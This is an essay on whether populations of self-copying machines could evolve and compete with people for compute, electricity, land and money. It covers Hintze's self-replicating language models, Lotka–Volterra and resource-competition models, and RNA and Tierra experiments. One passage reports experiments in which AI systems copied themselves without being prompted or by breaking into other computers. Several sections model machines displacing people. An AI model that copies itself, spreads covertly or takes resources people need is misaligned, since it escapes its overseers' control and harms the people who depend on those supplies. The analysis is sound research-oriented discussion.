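# Competition among autonomous machines for scarce resources, and whether a machine ecology could evolve on its own

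## What is a machine ecology, and what would machines compete for?

A machine ecology is a population of machines, which may be software or robots, whose numbers and traits depend more on how the machines interact with each other and their surroundings than on what a designer chose. The idea comes from biology, where ecologists ask which species can live together on a given supply of food, water and space, and evolutionary biologists ask which inherited traits spread. Both questions apply to machines because machines also depend on resources that can run short, such as processor time, electricity, hardware and money. People need many of the same resources. If machines multiplied without anyone deciding how many there should be, they might mostly crowd out one another, or they might crowd out people.

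Probably nothing outside laboratory simulations yet fits the full definition. Companies decide which AI systems to train, how many copies to run and when to withdraw them. But the parts of a machine ecology exist separately, and the idea is much older than the computer.

### Where the idea came from

In 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* as a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He proposed that machines undergo something like natural selection, in which people build more of the useful ones and let the rest die out. He saw that the analogy was weak in one respect, because machines could not reproduce without people. This gave machines and people common interests, which he expected to last until machines developed reproductive organs of their own.

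In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could have such organs. A machine that builds its offspring from a description must also pass the description on, but a description that contained itself would never end. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, explains that he solved this by using the description twice. A building unit reads a tape as instructions and constructs the new machine. A copying unit then duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and the duplicate goes into the offspring. Cells use DNA in the same two ways. Because the offspring builds from the duplicate, a copying error on the tape passes down to all later generations, as von Neumann intended. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he knew of simpler ways for a machine merely to copy itself, but he was looking for the logical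 requirements for machines that evolve. He left fuel and repair out of the design.

Nils Aall Barricelli, a visitor to von Neumann's group in Princeton, ran self-copying programs on a computer in 1953. His replicators were patterns of whole numbers in a row of memory cells. *From Idea to Reality* describes runs in 1959 and 1960 in which these patterns competed for memory on a small scale. When two patterns tried to copy themselves into the same location, they had to play a simple game, and the winner took the location.

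The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Robot* (1999) that robot industries competing with one another for matter, energy and space could push the prices of these resources beyond what people can pay. The historian George Dyson borrowed Butler's title for a 1997 book that describes the whole network of computers and software, including the people in it, as evolving.

### The three conditions for natural selection

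Biologists' vocabulary applies to machines with little change. A replicator is anything that is copied and whose features affect how often it is copied. A gene is a replicator, and so is a computer file that people or programs duplicate. A variant is a version of a replicator that differs from others in some inherited feature, and a lineage is a line of descent from one ancestor through successive copies. Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because some variants leave more surviving copies than others.

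The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* explains that philosophers of biology also distinguish the replicator from the "interactor", the thing that interacts with the environment. The two need not be the same. In an AI system, the replicator would be the stored file of weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), and the interactor would be the running program.

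In *The Units of Selection*, the geneticist Lewontin (1970) gave three conditions under which a population evolves by natural selection: its members differ (variation), different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (heredity). He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through files as well as genes.

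In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built a software case in which each condition can be checked separately. A language model is a program trained on text to produce text piece by piece. Hintze's replicators are very small language models that inherit a string of computer code, the genome. A surrounding program, which he calls the box, runs the genome, and the genome trains a new model on a copy of itself. The box then prompts the new model, which writes the genome out again. The genome therefore serves both as instructions and as material to copy, as in von Neumann's design.

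Variation comes from the writing step, because the model picks each character with some randomness and sometimes gets one wrong. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and took 20 offspring in each, of which 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. None of the miscopied offspring were viable, since almost any change to working code breaks it.

To see heredity, he needed a harmless mutation, so he added comment lines, which the computer copies but never executes. In one surviving mutant, the word "ever" had become "evs.", and all 20 of its offspring carried the misspelling. So did all 20 offspring of one of those.

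For differential reproduction he set up a population of 100 descended from a deliberately poor copier. Each member received a compute budget B of 40 trillion arithmetic operations, spent C of it on its own training, and paid R, one trillion, for each offspring. The number of offspring was therefore

k = (B − C) / R, rounded down.

The ancestor spent 15.6 trillion on training and so left 24 offspring, but only about 5.5% of them were exact copies. The box pooled everyone's offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. Sixteen generations later, the rate of exact copying had reached 92%, and all 88 working members of the population descended from the ancestor through the same two mutations. This happened without anyone scoring the models, because the better copiers left more working offspring.

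Fitness is the expected number of viable copies a variant leaves, where viable means able to leave copies in turn. An earlier run by Hintze shows why only viable copies should count. He chose parents by how few resources they used to reproduce, without checking whether their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not reproduce, and the population was extinct in generation 18.

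A niche is the set of resources and conditions that allows a population to maintain itself. These replicators have a very narrow niche, consisting of a programming-language interpreter, a compute allowance and a box that repeatedly prompts them to produce offspring.

The three conditions also explain why self-copying alone is not evolution. A language model that duplicates its own weight file makes a perfect copy, and Hintze points out that a lineage of perfect copies has no variation for selection to work on. Several different models copying themselves perfectly could still undergo selection for a while, until only the fastest copier remained. But software variation need not come from random errors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) lists a second route for AI systems, in which later models or agents inherit improvements that earlier ones learned.

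### Competition and selection are separate things

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps, with little human direction at each step. Competition within a machine's working life requires only a shortage. If two agents need the same processor tonight and only one gets it, they have competed, and one task finishes late. But nothing evolves if both agents start again each night from the same unchanged files and in the same numbers.

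Selection can occur without a shortage. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and the strain that divides faster becomes a larger share of the total. If the strains start out equal and one doubles every 20 minutes while the other doubles every 30, the faster one makes up 89% of the population after three hours, though neither has taken anything from the other.

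A contest over a processor matters for evolution when the outcome changes how many copies each side leaves and those copies inherit the winning trait. This could happen even if the machines do not copy themselves, for instance if a company deployed more of whichever agent version finished on time. Contests among very aggressive machines could have no such effect if their operator made the same number of copies of each regardless of the outcome. So evidence that AI agents fight over resources is not by itself evidence that they evolve to do so.

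### Three populations that people tend to confuse

Firms copy and replace AI products in very large numbers. A company trains a model, runs many copies for customers, and retires it when a better one is ready. People do the copying and set the selection criteria, much as Butler described for steam engines and watches. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this kind of arrangement a breeder scenario. They contrast it with an ecosystem scenario, in which success means persisting and spreading in an open environment.

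Computer viruses and worms also copy themselves, and have spread across real machines since the 1980s, though people write most of the changes from one version to the next. For language models, the evidence of self-copying comes from tests. Hintze asked nine flagship models to write a self-replicating genome for his box, and five produced one whose offspring also replicated. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt to do so, or by breaking into other computers. They concede that none of this is "yet a consequence of evolution" but think it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario, and soon. Hintze thinks lineages of large models competing for compute and energy are still far off, partly because such models are costly to run and their covert spread would be easy to detect. Neither side has yet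 shown open-ended evolution of capable models.

Physical machines can so far do only part of the work of building other machines. In the 1950s Lionel Penrose and Homer Jacobson made devices in which simple ready-made units joined into copies of an existing arrangement. Robots now do much of the assembly in some factories, including some that make robots. But people supply the parts, the power and the repairs, and no population of machines yet produces its successors from raw materials.

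The difference matters because we can learn little about one population from evidence about another. A computer worm can copy itself a million times without adding any processors to the world, because it runs on hardware that people built for other reasons. It stops spreading when it runs out of vulnerable machines. A population of self-building factories would not have that limit, but it would also need land and ore.

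### What machines need, and whether people need it too

In the table, people need something directly if they consume or use it themselves to live, and indirectly if they rely on services that use it.

| Input | What machines use it for | Do people need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (processor time and working memory) | Training and running AI systems | Indirectly: hospitals, banks and phone networks run on it |
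| Electricity | Powering and cooling processors, charging robots | Directly: heat, light, refrigeration, pumped water |
| Chips | The processors themselves | Indirectly for the chips in phones, cars and medical devices; hardly at all for processors that only run AI |
| Memory chips and storage | Holding weights, working data and copies | Indirectly, through phones, computers and cars |
| Bandwidth | Moving data and copies between computers | Indirectly: payments, calls, emergency services |
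| Raw materials | Buildings, wiring, cooling, robot bodies | Directly for land and fresh water; indirectly for copper and most other metals |
| Money | Buying or renting everything above | Directly, since it buys food and housing |
| Access rights (accounts, passwords, permissions) | Getting into rented servers and online services | Hardly at all for credentials that only programs use; directly for bank accounts |

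The last column understates the overlap. A household has no use for a processor that only runs AI, but it can use the electricity the processor draws, and the factory that made the processor could perhaps have made something else. Money is the most general resource, because a machine that can pay can bid for anything on the list, including things it would buy only to resell.

Scarcity also works differently for each input. Information is hardly scarce, because copying a weight file leaves the original intact and takes only storage and a little bandwidth. Two programs cannot both use the same hour of processor time, and nobody can save an unused hour for later. Metals fall between these extremes, because a machine ties them up for years but they may then be recovered as scrap.

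*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of the work of Müller and colleagues, argues that because AI systems and humanity share resources, an efficient self-replicator will sooner or later divert ones that are vital to human survival. The premise is correct for electricity, land, water and money. But it isn't enough to establish the conclusion, because a population stops growing when it exhausts its limiting resource, the input whose shortage caps its growth, and people may not depend on that input. Self-copying programs that ran out of stolen passwords would stop spreading with the power grid barely affected. Programs that could earn money and buy electricity would instead be limited by resources people depend on.

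## Who competes with whom when people and machines need the same things?

Ecologists have studied how populations compete for the same resources for about a century. If two populations need exactly the same things, one should eventually displace the other, but both can persist if their needs differ enough. People and machines share only some needs, and in such cases the outcome depends on how much the needs overlap and how large each population can grow.

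### Complete competitors

In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause described experiments in which he put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, into one flask with one food supply, and one species died out. Ten years later the British Ecological Society held a symposium on whether this happens in general, and the speakers disagreed sharply. One speaker, Captain Diver, listed many similar species of plants and animals that apparently lived and fed together.

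In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1960) summed up the principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He chose ambiguous words on purpose, because nobody yet knew the principle's exact limits. Roughly, he meant that if two populations that don't interbreed occupy the same niche in the same territory, the one that multiplies even slightly faster will completely displace the other. He thought one would always be faster, since no two real populations multiply at exactly the same rate.

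Hardin illustrated this with a savings bank that has two depositors and pays one of them 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes half of each depositor's balance. The withdrawals don't change the depositors' relative shares, but the interest does, and eventually one of them has everything. Even when exclusion is certain, though, it can be too slow to matter. If the depositors start out equal and the interest compounds yearly, the one earning 2.01% needs about 47,000 years to hold 99% of the money.

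Hardin also conceded that nobody can test the principle on its own. When two similar species coexist, ecologists conclude that they have overlooked some difference between the niches and look for it. He defended this by comparing the principle to Newton's first law, which physicists also test only as part of a larger theory. But this means we can't use the principle to determine whether two particular populations are complete competitors. People and machines clearly are not, since people don't run on AI chips and machines don't eat. We need a theory of partial competitors to say anything about them.

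### Two populations in two equations

The standard theory is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra proposed in the 1920s. With P for the number of people and M for the number of machines, they are

dP/dt = rₚ P × (1 − (P + αM) / Kₚ)

dM/dt = rₘ M × (1 − (M + βP) / Kₘ)

The left-hand sides are how fast the two populations grow or shrink. The maximum growth rates, rₚ and rₘ, are how fast each would grow per head without crowding. The carrying capacities, Kₚ and Kₘ, are the sizes at which each would settle if it had the resources to itself.

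The competition coefficients, α and β, describe how the populations affect each other. α compares the effect of one more machine on people's growth with the effect of one more person, and β compares the effect of one more person on machines' growth with the effect of one more machine. As LibreTexts' *Lotka-Volterra formulation* explains, a coefficient of 2 means that each outsider slows a population's growth as much as two more of its own members would, and a coefficient of 1/2 means that two outsiders slow it as much as one more member would.

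Coexistence is stable if each population recovers after falling to low numbers. To test this for people, suppose that machines are at their carrying capacity and only a handful of people remain. Then P is close to zero, M equals Kₘ, and people's growth per head is

rₚ × (1 − αKₘ / Kₚ)

This is positive if αKₘ is smaller than Kₚ. Dividing both by Kₚ × Kₘ gives

α / Kₚ < 1 / Kₘ

The left side is the share of people's maximum growth rate that one machine takes away, and the right side is the share of machines' maximum growth rate that it takes away. So a few remaining people can recover only if each machine holds back other machines more than it holds back people. Swapping the roles gives the condition for machines, β / Kₘ < 1 / Kₚ, so each person must hold back other people more than they hold back machines. The textbook chapter *Competition* derives the same two conditions.

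In *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000), the ecologist Peter Chesson stated the result more generally. He distinguished equalizing mechanisms, which make competitors more equal in average fitness, from stabilizing mechanisms, which increase how strongly each population limits itself relative to how strongly it limits the other. Only stabilizing mechanisms are essential for coexistence, but equalizing mechanisms make it easier because evenly matched competitors need less stabilization.

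So in this model, whether people survive depends on whether machines compete more with each other than with people. To make that comparison, we have to express each effect as a share of the affected population's own maximum growth rate, as in the two conditions above. The usual textbook rule for coexistence, that each species must inhibit itself more than it inhibits the other, holds on that scale, but LibreTexts warns that it is wrong as stated. LibreTexts gives an example in which one species inhibits the other more strongly than itself (1.153 against 1) and both persist.

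If only one population can recover from low numbers, it excludes the other. If both can, they coexist. Neither condition depends on maximum growth rates, so machines that copy themselves in seconds would reach the same outcome as machines that take a year, only sooner. If neither population can recover from low numbers, one still disappears, and which one depends on their starting numbers and maximum growth rates.

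### Why a small overlap can still exclude people

Setting both growth rates to zero gives the numbers at which the two populations settle if both persist:

P = (Kₚ − αKₘ) / (1 − αβ)

M = (Kₘ − βKₚ) / (1 − αβ)

Suppose people's carrying capacity is 100 and both coefficients are 0.5. The table shows the effect of raising only the machines' carrying capacity.

| Machines' carrying capacity | People settle at | Machines settle at | Share of machines' maximum growth that one machine removes | Share of people's maximum growth that one machine removes |
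|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 1.00% | 0.50% |
| 150 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 0.67% | 0.50% |
| 190 | 6.7 | 186.7 | 0.53% | 0.50% |
| 200 | 0 | 200 | 0.50% | 0.50% |

When there is room for 200 machines and 100 people, people disappear. Each machine then takes up the same share of both totals, 1 place out of 200 among machines and half a place out of 100 among people. Machines therefore crowd people as much as they crowd each other, even though both coefficients are still 0.5 and a machine counts as 1 in the machines' equation but only 0.5 in the people's.

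The coefficient also depends on the unit we use to count machines. If we counted them in racks of ten, α would be 5 instead of 0.5 and the machines' carrying capacity would be 20 instead of 200. The product αKₘ, which people's survival depends on, would still be 100. We therefore learn little from a claim that machines overlap with people by some percentage unless it comes with an estimate of how many machines there could be.

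*Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Population Systems* (2017) combines the two conditions into one range, which in the symbols used here is

1/β > Kₚ/Kₘ > α

In the example, machines and people coexist if the machines' carrying capacity lies between 50 and 200. Below 50, the machines die out. If both coefficients were 0.9, the upper limit would be 111, and if they were 0.1, it would be 1,000. A smaller overlap therefore lets people withstand a larger machine population, but with any overlap, people would still die out if the machine population could grow large enough.

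Coexistence is also a very low standard. At a machine carrying capacity of 190, the condition for coexistence still holds, but there are 93% fewer people than there would be without machines. Proving that machines compete mainly with one another would therefore establish only that people don't disappear altogether, not that they do well.

One weakness of the example is that it raises the machines' carrying capacity without changing α, which assumes that the additional machines draw on people's supplies as heavily as the earlier ones. If the additional machines lived on something that people don't use, the average machine would affect people less. Suppose that the carrying capacity doubles to 200, and that α falls to 0.25 because half of the machines now take nothing that people need. People then settle at about 57 instead of disappearing. The effect on people therefore depends on where the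 additional machines get their resources. A new solar farm in an empty desert can support as many machines as a new claim on a city's grid, with much less effect on people.

The two coefficients needn't be equal either. *Evolution equations with applications to population dynamics* (2021) considers a population that lives on only some of the resources its competitor can use. The competitor affects this population at least as strongly as its own members do, while it affects the competitor less. Machines that could use only grid electricity would be in this weaker position. People would be in it if machines could use everything people use plus other resources, such as sunlight in orbit.

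### How rivalry among machines could leave less for people

The Lotka–Volterra equations contain no resource. They describe crowding and leave out what the populations are short of. In 1982 the ecologist David Tilman proposed an approach that starts from the resource itself. According to the course notes *WLF 448*, he used the Monod equation, which links growth per head to how much of the resource is available. A simpler version, in which growth rises in a straight line, is enough to show how it works:

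growth per head = e·a·R − m

R is the amount of the resource available, a is how much of it one individual takes up for each unit available, e is how much growth it gets from each unit taken up, and m is the rate of losses. For machines, losses would be breakdowns, deletions and shutdowns. Growth is zero when e·a·R equals m, and the level at which this happens is

R* = m / (e·a)

R* is the lowest level of the resource at which a population can still replace its losses. A population that has the resource to itself grows until it has drawn the resource down to its R*. A newcomer with a lower R* can still grow at that level, which draws the resource down further and makes the original population shrink. When populations compete for a single resource at steady levels, the one with the lowest R* displaces the others.

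Suppose people need the resource to stay at 8 or above, and a type of machine has m = 0.2, e = 0.1 and a = 0.1. Its R* is 20. On a common supply, people would draw the resource down to 8 and these machines would die out. But a company might pay to keep them running on a separate supply in a data centre, where they compete only with each other. A variant that gets twice as much out of each unit has an R* of 10 and displaces the original. A later variant that also breaks down half as often has an R* of 5 and displaces that one. If somebody now connects the two supplies, the machines will hold the resource at 5, and people will decline.

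Each round of competition here removed the machines that needed the most resources, without any machine doing anything to a person. The machines that remained could run on less than people need to live. Their efficiency does not help people, because the machines multiply until they have used up whatever they saved. The same reasoning would apply if machines competed only with each other and had no tendency to harm people.

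The story requires machine numbers to grow whenever there is enough of the resource, but today companies decide how many copies run. It also relies on the assumptions behind the rule, which Armstrong and McGehee (1980) listed in *Competitive Exclusion* after revisiting Volterra's 1928 proof that two species can't persist indefinitely on one resource. The proof assumes that the populations interact only through the resource, that the resource is the same everywhere and uniform in quality, that conditions don't change over time, and that differences of age or state within a population don't matter. Ecologists have found that coexistence becomes possible in many cases where one of these assumptions fails.

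Armstrong and McGehee simulated two predators living on one prey. The first could get by on a prey level of 100 and the second needed 110, so the second should have died out. It survived because the first predator made the prey population rise and fall, and the average over a full cycle was more than the second needed. Something similar might happen with electricity, which can be scarce in the evening and nearly free at noon, although a fluctuating supply doesn't by itself guarantee that both users survive.

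Chance also affects the outcome, even when every machine is a program and the rules are fixed. In *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (2022), simulated foragers competed in runs that differed only in their random numbers. In some runs one population excluded the other within a season, while in others the two lived together for more than a million generations. Hardin reported a comparable result from Thomas Park's work with flour beetles. In more than a decade of experiments, one of the two species always died out, but under some fixed conditions which one died out varied.

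*Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems* (2018) shows how two consumers can coexist on two resources if each is the better competitor for a different one. For example, people might keep farmland while machines took most of the electricity. This helps people only if they can live mainly on the resource they are better at getting, and modern farming also needs electricity.

### Does Gause's law apply to people and AI?

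Several recent writers have treated people and AI systems as two species in competition. Ugo Bardi makes the argument most directly in *The Limits to AIs*. In his view, AI systems would compete with people for energy and minerals and would not need to fight them. Sunlight is their most abundant source of energy on Earth, so they would want land for solar panels, while people want it for crops. In the extreme case, AI systems would cover the whole planet with panels, and nothing biological could live there.

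Bardi doesn't expect this to happen. He compares the future boundary between people and machines to a treeline, the altitude above which grass can grow but trees can't. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people live. He estimates that 30 to 40% of the ice-free land is poor for solar power but decent for people. Machines would also tend to leave for space, where a panel receives an uninterrupted 1,360 watts per square metre, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground.

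The treeline comparison is less reassuring than Bardi makes it sound. Trees can't grow above the treeline, but a solar panel still works in a cloudy country, though less well. By the R* rule, a growing machine population would spread to poorer sites as long as those sites returned the resources used to occupy them, and machines that needed less could occupy more of them. So the boundary would hold only if expanding into space stayed cheaper than expanding into the next field. It might, but Gause's law and the figures for sunlight aren't enough to show that, because much of the cost is in launching the panels and cooling the computers in orbit.

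*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares AI to an invasive species. A predator depends on its prey's survival, but an invader that does the same things as a native species, only better, doesn't need that species. The paper argues that AI systems are "explicitly designed to occupy" the human niche, because developers build them to do what people have traditionally done. Here "niche" means an occupation. An AI system that writes contracts does a lawyer's work but doesn't need a lawyer's food or housing, so their ecological niches are very different. The two do compete for the client's money, though, and money buys food and housing. Doing the same work can therefore lead to competition for the same resources through wages, prices and ownership, which the ecological model doesn't include.

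According to *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025), who competes with whom depends on whom the machines serve. If AI agents act for their users, then two agents that try to buy the same concert ticket are two people competing by proxy, and any harm falls on the person whose agent loses. The paper describes people and AI as two species competing for finite resources only if agents are driven by their own survival. The proxy description seems closer to the truth for most AI agents today. Under that description, a machine that outbids someone is spending another person's money, so machines compete with some people on behalf of others.

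Hintze is more cautious. He cites Hardin's principle as a reason to ask whether AI systems could compete with people, but says he can't answer whether the two would share a niche.

I think caution is right, because people and machines differ from two species in a flask in ways that could change the result. For one thing, their needs only partly overlap, so Hardin's strict principle doesn't cover them.

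Unlike bacteria in a flask, people can also increase the supply of a resource. New power stations that serve both populations equally raise both carrying capacities together, and people lose nothing. But people can end up worse off than before if the new stations serve only machines and those machines also take land and water.

People can also reserve supplies. If a law sets aside enough farmland, water and power for 40 people, and machines can't get at any of it, competition from machines can't push the number of people below 40, however large the machine population becomes. The equations have no such floor because they assume that people and machines can both reach all the supplies. At present people own nearly all the inputs, not just a reserve, and a machine gets electricity because somebody pays for it. The coefficient α therefore depends on prices and laws as much as on physical needs,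 and it could change quickly if a government changed the rules.

The equations hold people's carrying capacity fixed, but machines could lower it without consuming anything that people consume, for instance by heating rivers or shading fields. They could also raise it by improving crops. Human numbers don't follow the equation well either. In many rich countries births have fallen as incomes have risen, so the population is not limited by its food supply. P may be easier to interpret as how much people can consume than as how many people there are, and on that reading people could lose a great deal long before anyone died.

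Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, caution that Chesson's methods work best with a single limiting factor and usually can't handle communities with many species. A real machine ecology would probably be such a community, because it would have many kinds of machine with different needs.

So the argument from Gause's law that machines would displace people doesn't hold as it stands, but a weaker claim does. Suppose machines could maintain and multiply themselves without people, using supplies that nobody had reserved, and what finally limited their numbers was something people also need. Then a merely partial overlap between the machines' needs and people's would not protect people, and competition among the machines could make things worse.

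The first of those conditions is the furthest from being met, and the equations leave it out. They allow only harm between the two populations, but machines now depend on people for power, chips and repairs. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model this dependence. In their model, each running AI system either spends some of its resources on a service to people or puts them all into its own replication. Systems in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can disable many at once, and people then decide which to restore. If people favour the systems that helped them, helping improves a system's chance of being restored, and selection can favour it even though it slows replication in normal times.

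This works only if people can tell which systems helped them and the systems can't easily restore themselves. Even then, it can fail if AI systems can keep growing without human help, because people's limited capacity for repairs is spread over more and more systems until the insurance is no longer worthwhile. Lo and Zhao also find that selection can favour some helpful behaviour, but less than people need to survive.

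In the model, if AI lineages can't restore themselves at all, a decline in people also reduces the number of machines they restore, so machines become scarcer and do less harm before the human population reaches zero. If the machines can restore themselves, this limit disappears, and a decline in human numbers can cause further decline. These results depend on assumed equations, and nobody has measured the quantities in them for real AI systems. But they suggest that α is not a fixed property of machines. It could be negative while machines need people and do useful work for them, and rise as that need goes away.

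## What does selection favour among programs that copy themselves?

The R* argument assumed that machines needing less of a scarce resource would appear and displace the others. Whether that happens depends on what lets one variant leave more copies than another. Researchers have run experiments on this since the 1960s, first with molecules and later with programs. Fast copiers won in some experiments, but in others the outcome depended on copying accuracy, theft, or which rivals were present.

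### How quickly a better copier takes over

Suppose a variant leaves 10% more copies per generation than the rest of its population. The ratio of the variant to the rest then grows by a factor of 1.1 every generation. If the variant starts at 1% of the population, the ratio is 1 to 99, so it has to grow 99-fold before the variant makes up half. The number of generations n follows from

1.1ⁿ = 99, so n = ln 99 / ln 1.1 ≈ 48

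A variant that leaves 10% more copies per generation than its rivals takes about 48 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half. That is seven weeks at one generation a day, or two days at one an hour. Another 48 generations bring it to 99%. A variant with an advantage of only 1% takes about 460 generations to get from 1% to half, which is less than three weeks at one generation an hour.

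Reaching 1% in the first place is harder than the formula implies, because a new variant starts as a single copy and may by chance leave no copies of itself. If the number of copies each program in the new line makes follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.1, while the rest of the population just replaces itself, the line dies out about 82% of the time. Most improvements therefore vanish before they spread. The formula also holds the advantage at 10% however common the variant becomes, which is often wrong.

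### Does the fastest copier win?

The classic test used the RNA genome of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, put the RNA in a test tube with its building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. After 20 minutes they moved a small part of the product to a fresh tube, and they repeated this until they had made 74 transfers. They gradually cut the interval to five minutes so that the molecules finished first would supply most of the RNA for the next tube.

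The RNA needs genes for the virus's coat and for part of the copying enzyme when it multiplies in a bacterium, but it needed neither in the tube. After the fourth transfer, the tubes produced no more RNA that could infect bacteria, and by the 74th the molecule had lost 83% of its length. It produced RNA 2.6 times as fast by weight as the original. Because each molecule was shorter, that meant about 15 times as many new molecules in the same time.

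Selection favoured faster copying here, but only among molecules that the enzyme could still copy. *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* notes that the final RNA had lost all three of its genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognises. A molecule without that sequence would have been even shorter, but it would have left no copies.

In *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), from the same laboratory, cut the supply of one building block to a hundredth of the normal amount. A variant from their earlier work doubled every 1.81 minutes under this shortage. After 50 transfers on short supplies, they had a variant that doubled every 1.16 minutes, although it was no shorter than the earlier one. They also selected for growth in the presence of a chemical that slows copying,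 and the resulting variant had an advantage only when the chemical was present. It doubled every 2.0 minutes with the chemical, against 4.1 for its predecessor, but both doubled every minute without it.

Hintze's language-model replicators show an even clearer case of a slower copier winning. In the population that went from 5.5% to 92% exact copies, the first successful mutation increased the computation needed to copy. Its carrier used 18.5 trillion operations for training, compared with the ancestor's 15.6 trillion, and so left 21 offspring instead of 24. But 12 of those 21 were exact copies, compared with 2 of the ancestor's 24. The second mutation raised the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. This reduced training to 14.5 trillion operations, and 21 of 25 offspring were exact copies. Both mutations accidentally deleted a line break, which disabled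 two settings at once.

The RNA experiment and the run in which a sterile mutant wiped out Hintze's population both rewarded speed. But a shorter RNA molecule had an advantage only if the enzyme could still copy it, whereas Hintze's rule rewarded fast training even when it produced no working offspring. A programmer who selects for a convenient substitute for reproduction can therefore end up with programs that don't reproduce.

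Selection on both accuracy and cost produced something much more like the shrinking RNA. Hintze followed a single lineage, testing two offspring at each step and continuing with the one that scored better on

accuracy² / cost

The number of operations needed to make a copy fell from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion, a more than 20,000-fold cut. During this decline, the lineage lost its attention layer, the component that a language model uses to relate each piece of text to earlier ones. A model that only has to reproduce one fixed string doesn't need this layer, because it can store which character belongs in which position. The genome also carried a short story that no part of the program used. Two deletions shortened it from 2,141 bytes to 1,282, so every later copy took fewer operations. This lineage had no rivals, so the experiment shows how much a copier can lose and still copy, but not how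 fast such a variant would spread.

Selection does not always reduce the resources that programs need to copy themselves, though. In another lineage, Hintze chose offspring only by how well a small controller in the genome caught narrow falling blocks and avoided wide ones. The controller performed perfectly after 107 steps. But a mutation at step 2 had doubled the resources needed for copying in most of the models that carried it, and it persisted because those resources did not affect which offspring he kept. A third lineage carried 100 facts that the model could recall when prompted. Recalling them brought no advantage, and after 300 steps mutations had altered 26 of them.

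A shortage alone is not enough for the R* argument to hold, because selection favours machines that use less of a resource only if using less lets them leave more working copies. If an owner pays the electricity bill and copies whichever machine does the best work, a wasteful machine may leave more copies than an efficient one.

### Parasites and moving targets

In the RNA and language-model experiments, the researchers' rules mostly determined what made a good copier. The other replicators present can matter just as much. Around 1990 the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which self-copying programs shared one memory and competed for processor time and space. Ray wrote the first program himself, and copying errors produced the variants. Shorter programs took less time to copy, so they spread. Some became so short that they lost the copying instructions and reproduced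 by running a neighbour's.

These parasites needed complete programs to exploit, so their advantage shrank as they became common and their hosts became scarcer. The 48-generation formula does not account for this. Hosts that the parasites could not exploit then had an advantage. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) reports that hyper-parasites appeared later still and used the parasites' method of exploitation to reproduce themselves.

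When two populations coevolve, changes in each alter what selection favours in the other. A new variant may win simply because its rivals have adapted to the old one. Suppose parasites reduce an ordinary program's copies by 20%, while resistance prevents this loss but requires extra instructions that reduce copies by 5%. The resistant program then leaves 95 copies for every 80 that the ordinary one leaves, so it spreads. If the parasites die out for lack of hosts, the ordinary program leaves 100 copies for every 95 that the resistant one leaves, and it comes back.

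Each winner can beat the one before it without the programs steadily improving, because the latest winner might still lose to an earlier one. Checking for improvement requires running the newest variant against the oldest, and both against outsiders that neither has met. Coevolution speeds up change, whether or not the change is progress. The Qβ virus, for instance, accumulates mutations more than three times as fast when the bacteria it infects evolve alongside it as when experimenters supply fresh bacteria every day.

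### Copying that starts from random code

Ray and Hintze both started with a working replicator. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) showed that this isn't necessary. One of its experiments filled a grid with 16-byte programs made of random bytes and ran them on an emulated Z80, a simple processor from the 1970s. At each step the computer picked two neighbours, joined them end to end and ran the result for 256 instructions, during which either half could overwrite the other. It also occasionally changed random bytes. The computer had no command for copying a program and did not score the programs.

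The first self-copying programs to appear used the stack, an area of memory that the processor fills from the end backwards. Here the end lay inside the second of two neighbouring programs, so values that the first pushed onto the stack overwrote part of the second. After several generations of these replicators, more robust ones that used the Z80's memory-copying instructions took over the grid.

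*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when programs are also given calculations to do. The experiment started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, divided among 32 areas, each with its own polynomial (a formula such as x² + 1) to calculate. In each round, a program that gets its test calculations wrong has a 30% chance of an encounter with another program. One that gets them right has a chance of up to 100%, which falls as it uses more steps.

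A correct answer therefore gives a program more opportunities to copy itself, but the program must still do the copying. This differs from Avida, an older system in which programs that solve tasks receive extra processor time and so run a built-in copying instruction sooner. In the new system, a program that solves its task but cannot copy itself is soon overwritten by a neighbour that can.

The first successful replicators filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because they overwrote programs that could calculate. A second type then replaced them. It used a single instruction to copy a whole block of memory, so its copying code took only a few bytes and left the rest free for calculation. The number of solved tasks recovered and then grew.

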